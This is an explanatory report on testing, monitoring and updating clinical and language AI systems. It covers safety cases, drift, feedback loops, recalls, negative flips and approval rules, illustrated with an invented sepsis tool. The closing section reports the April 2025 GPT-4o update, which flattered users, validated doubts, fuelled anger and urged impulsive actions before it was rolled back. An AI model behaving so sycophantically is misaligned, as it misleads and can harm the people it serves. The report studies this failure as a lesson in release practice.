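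A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each one to evidence. For the sepsis tool, the main claim might be that missed cases on this hospital's general adult wards lead to at most 6 serious harms in 10,000 admissions. A full safety case would cover the other hazards too.

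| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 100 of 500 sepsis cases | A test at hospitals that supplied no training data | The confidence interval goes up to 118 |
| Clinicians find at least half of the missed patients | Simulated night shifts | The nurses knew that researchers were watching |
| At most one in ten of the patients nobody finds suffers serious harm | Estimates from five intensive care doctors | The estimates ranged from 4% to 30% |

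Together, the three claims give 5 serious harms, which is within the limit. This layout lets a reviewer see what happens if one of the claims is wrong. With 118 missed patients, the result is 5.9 serious harms, and the main claim still holds. If clinicians find only one in five of the missed patients, the result is 8, and if the most pessimistic doctor's estimate of 30% is right, it is 15. The provider should therefore spend its time on the second and third claims, although a larger test of the model would probably be easier to arrange.

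A thorough safety case can also be worthless. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

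AI providers can easily make the same mistake, especially with a popular product. A reviewer can check for it by tracing one number back to the original records, to see whether it comes from the version on sale and from patients like those at the hospital. The reviewer can also ask for the results that went against the provider. If there are none after two years of development, either nobody looked for them or somebody left them out. The reviewer can then ask what the team changed because of the safety case, and what result would have stopped the release. A team that used the case to make decisions can usually answer quickly, perhaps by pointing to a ward it excluded or a launch it delayed.

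Besides reading the documents, the reviewer should visit a ward at night. If, according to the safety case, clinicians find half of the missed patients, a nurse should be able to say when she last checked the patients who had no alert.

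## Monitoring the system in use

A safety case relies on evidence from before release. After release, the hospital may admit different patients, replace its laboratory equipment or treat infections differently, and the sepsis tool may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The provider and the hospital need a way to notice this early.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift can affect the inputs, how common the outcome is, or the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, call a change in the inputs alone "covariate shift" and a change in the relation "concept drift". Many researchers call a change in how common the outcome is "label shift".

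| What changes | Example at the invented hospital | Signal | When the signal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A new geriatric ward raises the patients' average age | Ages, readings or missing values differ from the training data | Within hours or days |
| How common the outcome is | More planned surgery lowers the share of patients with sepsis | The share of patients with a confirmed diagnosis | After doctors confirm the diagnoses |
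| The relation between them | Routine paracetamol after surgery hides fevers | More errors among patients with similar readings | After confirmation, once there are enough cases |

These changes often occur together, since a geriatric ward would probably bring both older patients and more sepsis. Monitoring detects the change in inputs first, but that change isn't evidence of harm. The model may work well for older patients, in which case the only loss is the morning an analyst spent investigating the alarm.

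The true outcome can take a long time to learn. A laboratory may need days to grow bacteria from a blood sample, and a specialist may not review the record for weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign. A hospital could track how well a model built to predict 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival. For the sepsis tool, the earlier outcome might be a transfer to intensive care within two days. Transfers also depend on free beds, so a change in the number of transfers is only a reason to look at the records.

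### What a control chart can miss

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that the measure should rarely cross if nothing has changed. Many of these charts come from manufacturing, where the data are more uniform than in a hospital.

Suppose the invented hospital admits 200 patients a week. The tool alerts staff to 13.5% of them, or 27. If n is the number of admissions and p is the share with an alert, the standard deviation of the weekly count is

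√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(200 × 0.135 × 0.865) ≈ 4.8.

Limits set three standard deviations above and below the mean are about 12 and 42 alerts a week. If nothing changes, only about 3 weeks in 1,000 would fall outside them by chance, so 60 alerts in one week would be a clear sign of trouble.

In the earlier case, sepsis falls from 5% to 2% of admissions and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 30% to 14%. The tool still raises about 23 alerts a week, well inside the chart's limits. The count would cross the lower limit in only about one week in a hundred, so the chart could look normal for a year or two while nurses lose patience with the tool.

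A much more dangerous change can produce the same count. Suppose sepsis stays at 5%, but drift cuts the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 40%.

| Each week | Normal | Sepsis falls to 2% | Sensitivity falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 14% | 17% |
| Missed patients | 2 | Fewer than 1 | 6 |

Alert counts therefore can't replace checked outcomes. The share of correct alerts is similar in the last two columns, so checking only patients with alerts isn't enough, and someone also has to review patients without one. In a random sample of 200 patients without an alert, a reviewer would find about 2 missed cases in normal times and 7 after the fall in sensitivity. At ten minutes per record, the review would take about 33 hours. Reviewing only the patients who later went to intensive care would be quicker and would find many of the worst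 cases, but it wouldn't give the overall rate of missed cases.

Even with checked outcomes, the hospital has to wait for enough cases. The tool normally catches 8 patients a week, and the lower limit, three standard deviations below that, is less than zero, so no weekly count could cross it. Over four weeks the tool normally catches 32 patients, and the lower limit is about 15. If sepsis falls to 2%, the tool would catch about 13 in four weeks, so the chart would probably signal within the first four weeks.

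A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect smaller changes because it adds up the weekly shortfalls. For instance, the hospital could subtract 2 from each week's shortfall in alerts, to allow for chance, and keep a running total that never goes below zero. If alerts fell from 27 to 23 a week, the total would grow by about 2 a week and reach a limit of 20 after about ten weeks. The hospital still wouldn't know whether sepsis had become rarer or the tool had become worse.

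Charting everything would add false alarms. With 20 independent weekly charts, each with three-standard-deviation limits, staff can expect one about every four months, in addition to those the tool itself produces.

### When a correct warning looks false

Recorded outcomes become misleading once staff act on the warnings, because a correct warning that leads to successful early treatment looks like a false alarm in the records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls this a negative feedback loop.

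In the invented hospital, suppose early treatment prevents sepsis in 100 of the 400 patients whom the tool correctly flags. Only 300 of the 1,350 alerts would then appear correct in the records, or 22% instead of 30%, and the apparent sensitivity would be 300 of 400, or 75% instead of 80%. If treatment prevented 200 cases, these figures would drop to 15% and 67%, so the tool would appear less accurate as it helped more patients.

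The distortion can be large. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true performance never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that relied on such figures might stop using a tool that was saving lives.

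A feedback loop can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers a machine to oxygenate the blood only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model gives a transplant patient a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next patient. The sepsis tool could have a milder version of this problem. If the hospital's definition of sepsis requires an order for antibiotics, an alert that prompts the order can help get a false alarm recorded as sepsis.

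There are several remedies, and all of them cost something.

**Withholding alerts at random.** The hospital hides the tool's output for a random sample of patients and compares predictions with outcomes in that group. If it does this for 5% of 10,000 admissions, the group includes only 25 patients with sepsis, so the margin of error for sensitivity is about 16 percentage points. About 20 of those 25 patients would also not receive a correct warning, which is hard to defend once the tool is part of normal care.

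Researchers can measure whether patients do better with the tool by randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use it or go without. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, during which the patients and the model may change.

**Tracking patients' outcomes.** The hospital can count deaths from sepsis, which takes little effort. But as Ansari and colleagues point out, a lack of improvement may mean that staff ignore the alerts or that the treatment doesn't work. A fall in deaths may be seasonal.

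**Estimating what would have happened without the tool.** Ansari and colleagues derive corrections for this. In terms of patient counts, the one for sensitivity is

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases ÷ (recorded cases + prevented cases).

In the invented hospital, this gives 1 − 100 ÷ (400 + 100) = 80%, the true figure. Prevented cases are hard to estimate because doctors treat sicker patients more often, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless. A provider that assumed 300 prevented cases instead of 100 would calculate a sensitivity of 86%. The method worked well in simulations, but it covers only a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, and a sepsis tool usually makes many.

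Ansari and colleagues also show that the share of patients without an alert who stay free of the condition needs no correction, as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts. This is another reason to review patients without an alert. But that assumption no longer holds if nurses visit those patients less often because they trust the tool.

These loops also matter for retraining because updating a model on such records can remove the signals that made its warnings useful, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

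### Evidence from device reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving their medical devices to the FDA. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, an instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products weren't necessarily the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their manufacturers may just have reported problems more diligently.

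The reports also lacked basic facts. None recorded the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in one the caller said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved.

The main weakness is that each report describes a single event, and better forms would not change that. Bad calibration, for example, is visible only across many patients, because even a well-calibrated device will give some healthy patients an 80% chance of disease. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without telling anyone.

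Recalls record problems serious enough for a manufacturer to act on. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same pathway. This suggests monitoring should be most intensive just after release.

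Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. They searched the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43. Someone monitoring only these public sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls, although a search by product name can miss some reports and the manufacturers may have had private complaints.

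Problems with how people used a device also seem to be linked to recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, but only 31 of the other 872. After adjustment for other factors, the hazard of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with usage problems, although the 95% interval ran from just below 1 to almost 11.

It is hard to tell how safe AI devices are from reports of adverse events and recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports adverse events for 5.2% of cleared AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, which are lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. Manufacturers can also correct a fault in an ordinary software update, which the recall figure excludes unless the update was labelled a recall. *From model failure to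 system harm*, a 2026 review, concludes that such reports can show that harm occurs but can't reliably estimate how often.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's checks missed

Monitoring can fail even when a company runs the system on its own servers and has far more data than a hospital. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how three bugs in the software and servers around its Claude language models degraded the models' answers in August and early September.

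The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, the bug affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

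Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It says these didn't reveal the problem partly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect a surge of complaints on 29 August to that day's traffic change.

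An average can hide a fault this small. If a bug doubled the failure rate from 10% to 20% for 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would rise only from 10% to 10.08%. A fault on one small ward would hardly change the sepsis tool's average across twenty hospitals. Reporting results separately for each ward, server and software version would make the fault easier to find, although figures for smaller groups are noisier.

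Anthropic fixed the routing fault on its main servers on 4 September, a month after it began. The company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, develop tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, and build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It also asked users to keep sending complaints, which had helped it isolate the bugs.

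### What to decide before release

A monitoring plan should specify what to measure, which results require action, who is responsible, how quickly they must respond, and when to restrict or withdraw the system. NSF says ISO/TS 24971-2 expects manufacturers to define how often they check for drift, what triggers retraining, and when they return to an earlier version. As with performance limits, these decisions should be made early, because after a bad month someone can always suggest waiting for one more month of data.

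Part of the plan for the sepsis tool might look like this:

| Measure | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible blood results | More than 5% in an hour | Hospital's IT team | One hour | Suspend scores and return to timed checks |
| Alerts per week | Below 12 or above 42 | Provider's analyst | Two working days | Check the inputs and review recent alerts |
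| Missed cases among 200 patients without an alert | 7 or more in four weeks | Hospital's sepsis specialist | One week | Use the tool only on wards with extra checks |
| Timed nursing checks completed | Below 90% on any ward | Ward manager | One week | Restore the checks or switch the tool off there |
| A death possibly linked to the tool | One | Provider's safety officer | Same day | Save the records, investigate and consider suspension |

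The fourth row monitors a risk control instead of the model, because the risk estimate assumes that nurses make these checks.

The condition for withdrawing the system should follow from the risk acceptability criterion. Suppose the limit is 6 serious harms in 10,000 admissions, clinicians find half of the missed patients, and one in ten of the others suffers serious harm. The limit then corresponds to 120 missed patients, while the provider expects 100. The hypothetical hospital takes almost a year to admit 10,000 patients, and the number missed would vary by about 10 by chance, so the hospital could barely detect this difference in a year.

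Twenty such hospitals together would admit that many patients in two and a half weeks. The provider should therefore pool the hospitals' data to find small changes and check each hospital separately for large ones. It needs a contract that requires hospitals to share outcomes, because its own servers may hold only inputs and scores.

The person who can withdraw the tool shouldn't have to ask the sales department first. Withdrawal is also risky because nurses may have come to depend on the alerts, so the plan has to name who will check the patients on the night the tool is withdrawn.

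### Duties under EU law

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. Providers of medical devices can add the Act's requirements to the monitoring they already do under device law if the level of protection is equivalent.

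Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system, even to fix a fault, in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

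It isn't entirely clear when these duties take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay is limited to Chapter III. Formally, then, the two articles have applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so the duties may have little practical effect before December 2027.

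For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only incidents that breach obligations to protect fundamental rights, and device law covers deaths and injuries. If the sepsis tool kept missing patients who speak little English and one of them died, the provider might have to report the death under device law and the possible discrimination under the AI Act.

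## Testing and releasing a changed model

When monitoring shows that the hypothetical sepsis tool has got worse, the provider will want to change it. The change can also harm patients, because the evidence in the safety case describes the old version. Before testing anything, the provider has to work out which earlier findings still hold.

### Kinds of change

NSF notes that clause 10 of ISO/TS 24971-2 treats concept improvement, retraining and continuous learning as separate options after release, with different implications for risk management. In ISO's terms, concept development produces the model's design, the training algorithm and the acceptance criteria, so improving the concept presumably means revisiting those choices. Retraining and continuous learning keep the design and change only the parameters. The provider or the hospital can also change the system around the model without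 changing the model's parameters.

| Change | Example for the sepsis tool | Earlier findings that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Concept improvement | A new design that also reads nurses' notes | Nearly all, including the list of hazards and the acceptance criteria |
| Retraining | The same design, with two more years of records | Error rates overall and for each group of patients; the choice of alert threshold |
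| Continuous learning | The parameters shift after every patient | All test results, from the first update onwards |
| Alert threshold | A lower threshold, to catch more cases | Sensitivity, specificity and the nurses' workload |
| Prompt | New instructions for a language model that reads the notes | How accurately it extracts symptoms, and in what format |
| Data feed | New laboratory equipment | Input checks, robustness tests and error rates |
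| Supplier's new version | A different language model behind the same interface | Every test of that component and of whatever uses its output |

Some findings remain valid after most changes to a model. Retraining doesn't alter how quickly untreated sepsis damages a kidney, so the estimate of harm from a missed case still holds if the new version misses the same sort of patient. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUC stays the same, but nurses get more false alarms and may start to ignore alarms.

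A model that learns continuously is the hardest kind to test because it has no final version. The provider can instead test the updating procedure by replaying several years of old records in order, letting the model learn as it would in use, and checking the error rates after every thousand patients. It can also save a copy of the model every week so that it can restore an earlier version. But a replay can't show how staff would have responded to the model's alerts, because the model didn't exist when the records were made.

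### How a better average can hide new harm

Suppose the provider retrains the model and tests both versions on the same 1,000 sepsis cases. The old version catches 800 and the new one 820.

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version misses | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The new version catches 60 patients the old one missed, but misses 40 the old one caught. Each of those 40 is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all tested cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which here is 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Other researchers divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40 of 800, or 5%, so a provider should state which rate it is using.

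To compare the two versions, the provider should use a paired test. The 900 cases on which they agree reveal nothing about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 100 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

z = (60 − 40) ÷ √(60 + 40) = 2.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0 to 4 percentage points. If the provider had tested the versions on separate groups of 1,000 patients, the margin of error would have been 3.4 points instead of 2.

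The test doesn't show who the 40 patients are. They could be scattered at random, or they could all be older patients without a fever, so somebody has to read their records.

It also matters whether staff would notice the new misses. Suppose that with the old version, clinicians find half of the 200 missed patients, and one in ten of the remaining 100 suffers serious harm, which makes 10 serious harms. With the new version, suppose they still find half of the 140 patients whom both versions miss, but only one in five of the 40 new misses, because they are used to getting an alert for patients like these. That leaves 70 + 32 = 102 patients whom nobody finds and, at the same rate, about 10.2 serious harms. The new version therefore does slightly more harm despite its better sensitivity.

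### When users have learned the old version's mistakes

An experiment by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* supports this worry. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if right and lost them 16 if wrong, or work out the correct answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

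After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only with small blue squares, for example. For others it introduced failures with objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. Players did better after the update when it introduced no new errors, but the others did worse than players would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again when it failed.

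Those failures were unusually easy to learn in the game because they followed simple patterns and each round ended with the answer. A nurse may see only a few sepsis cases a month and never hear how some of them ended, so nurses may have a vaguer idea of when to rely on the tool. That could make a new error less disruptive, but nurses could also take much longer to notice it.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the sepsis example, this is 760 of 800, or 95%. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital, reoffending and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Most real updates add proportionally much less data, so they should usually be more compatible.

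### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can include compatibility in the training itself. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right.

If λ (lambda) is 1, an error on one of those cases counts double. They found that a developer could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but that the loss grew as compatibility approached 100%. For a sepsis tool, that loss would mean missing patients whom a less constrained version would have caught.

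Two older remedies are ensembles, which combine several models to reduce the effect of any one model's peculiarities, and distillation, in which the new model is trained to reproduce the old one's outputs. Ensembles need more computing power, and plain distillation can copy the old model's mistakes.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapts distillation to language models by training a small set of extra parameters. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the model in training predicts correctly, the method trains it to match the new version's output. For other tokens, it trains the model to match the old version's. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. *MUSCLE* also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, since people may have learned to work around a familiar mistake.

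Later research has found similar trade-offs in other kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that learn new categories. Its method protects the old categories, but the model may learn the new ones less well. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) covers models that learn to decline unanswerable questions, which may lead them to decline some they used to answer correctly. Its method sets the threshold for abstaining by checking, on separate data, how many correct answers would be lost.

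Negative flips can also affect security. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", where an update undoes robustness the old model had. A provider therefore has to repeat its attack tests, even if the update was unrelated to security.

### Updates of language models

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single negative flip may be noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small models 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but while the newer model was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions, it was reliably worse on 10.3%, and physics was among the subjects where performance fell. A test with one run per question missed 42% of these reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it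 flagged were within the range of noise.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same mixture in much larger commercial models. They gave 900 tasks to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a change as reliable if it was statistically significant and the chance of success had moved by at least 20 percentage points.

| Update | Type of task | Change in average score (points) | Tasks reliably better | Tasks reliably worse |
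|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The researchers chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so these shares would probably be lower on easier tasks. A provider can't determine its own negative flip rate from this table, but it has good reason to expect a rate above zero.

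It would help to know in advance which answers an update will make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested warning signs in small open models and found that none worked best in every case. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions. For code and harder mathematics, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often.

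Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three updates they highlight had a clear net gain, 1.8 points, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The provider would also have to keep both versions running. Most of these signals need access to a model's internals, which commercial suppliers don't usually give.

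### Slow decline through approved updates

An approval rule that compares each update only with the previous version can allow small losses to add up. Suppose the provider accepts any version whose sensitivity is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. Ten updates can then lower the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 70% without breaking the rule. If the limit is instead two points below the original version's sensitivity, updates at 79% and 78% pass, but a third at 77% fails.

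Drug researchers call this decline "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure fell, so both declined over time.

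Feng and colleagues also simulated a manufacturer whose proposals first improved and then went up and down, and another that proposed a large improvement every time.

| Approval rule | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
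| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

A fixed limit against the original version prevents steady decline but doesn't protect later improvements. If the sepsis tool improves from 80% to 88%, a limit of two points below the original would still allow a later version to fall to 78%. Comparing each new version with every approved version avoids both problems, but good updates take longer to approve.

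The third rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period. If a provider tests ten bad versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The rule therefore sets a total error allowance for the period. Each test uses part of the allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the period.

The rule isn't safe in every setting, though. When the patient population changed so much that the ranking of versions kept reversing, final sensitivity was 63% under the rule, compared with 77% when the model was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

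Checking any such limit also requires enough data. If two versions disagree on 10% of sepsis cases and tie on a test of 500 cases, the provider can be 95% confident only that the new version is no more than 2.3 percentage points worse, so it would fail a two-point limit. If they tied on 1,000 cases, the figure would be 1.6 points and the new version would pass. The invented hospital takes two years to produce 1,000 sepsis cases.

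### Using the same test again

When developers test every new version on the same records, the test gradually becomes part of the training, because each result affects what they try next. They may be tempted to reuse the records because labelled sepsis cases are expensive.

Picking the version with the best test score also favors lucky ones, as it does with benchmarks. If 20 versions all have a true sensitivity of 80%, make independent errors and are tested on the same 500 cases, the best will score about 83%.

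The simplest remedy is to collect new test cases for each release. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the rules that limit errors use only monitoring data collected after the manufacturer has proposed a version. Another option, which requires less new data, is to let developers use one test set freely and withhold a second until they test the final candidate. However, the second set also becomes less reliable if the provider uses it for every release.

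Statisticians have also found ways to make a test set last longer by revealing less about it. With the Ladder method, developers see a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin; otherwise they see the old best again. With a reusable holdout, they learn only whether the result on the hidden data differs noticeably from the result on the training data. If it does, they also see the hidden-data result with a little random noise added. Feng and colleagues point out that these approaches can't evaluate an update that uses a measurement missing from the old records. For example, if the sepsis tool starts using a new blood marker, someone has to collect new data to test it.

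A collection of past failures is an exception. The provider can test every version on the patients whom earlier versions missed, any number of times, if it treats this as a check for known faults and doesn't report the score as the tool's sensitivity.

### From the test to full release

The provider should be able to rebuild exactly what it tested. NSF says manufacturers should now define in the risk management plan how they track versions of the device, the model, the training data and the test data. For the sepsis tool, the record should also include the alert threshold and any prompt. Otherwise, version 7 may work well in testing but reach the wards with version 6's threshold.

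The provider next runs regression tests, which check that the new version still does what the old one did. It might require a negative flip rate below 2%, no new misses on a list of critical cases, and no drop in the model's sensitivity for any patient group beyond that group's limit. The retrained version in the example has a negative flip rate of 4%, so it would fail the first requirement. The provider could then retrain it with a penalty for new errors, or decide that catching 60 other patients justifies an exception and write down why.

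A version that passes can run silently beside the old one. Both score every patient, but staff see only the old version's alerts. Twenty hospitals like the invented one would together admit about 10,000 patients in two and a half weeks, including 500 with sepsis. Suppose the versions disagree about 300 of these patients. At ten minutes per record, a specialist could review all 300 in 50 hours.

Silent running slightly favours the new version, because the old version's correct alerts can lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes those alerts look false in the records. If treatment prevents sepsis in a quarter of correctly flagged patients, as in the earlier example, about 5 of the 20 negative flips expected in this period would look like successes for the new version. The hospitals also need to decide beforehand whether anyone should act on a hidden alert for a patient who looks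 very ill.

Silent running can't show how nurses respond to the new alerts, so the next step is a limited release, perhaps on two wards, with somebody on call. The release can reveal a confusing screen within days, but it is a weak test for rare harm. If 1,000 patients pass through without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Rollback means returning to the earlier version. The provider should set the triggers for it in the monitoring plan and rehearse the process. The provider has to restore the model, the threshold and the software that prepares the inputs together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. Patients already on the wards need new scores, since the faulty version may have wrongly scored some of them as low risk.

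### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI took many of these steps before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

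Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI made many candidate versions of a model and tested a handful on users. The winning version was called HH internally.

| Check before release | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of behaviour | Generally good |
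| Safety evaluations | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI weighed the good numbers against the experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

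The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints started immediately. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

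Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases happened over months, and HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of them.

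OpenAI then changed its process. It said it would:

- treat behaviour problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- let volunteers try some versions early
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

These changes address what went wrong, although a promise to block a release is hard to assess until a popular version fails testing. The pressure that favoured HH also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

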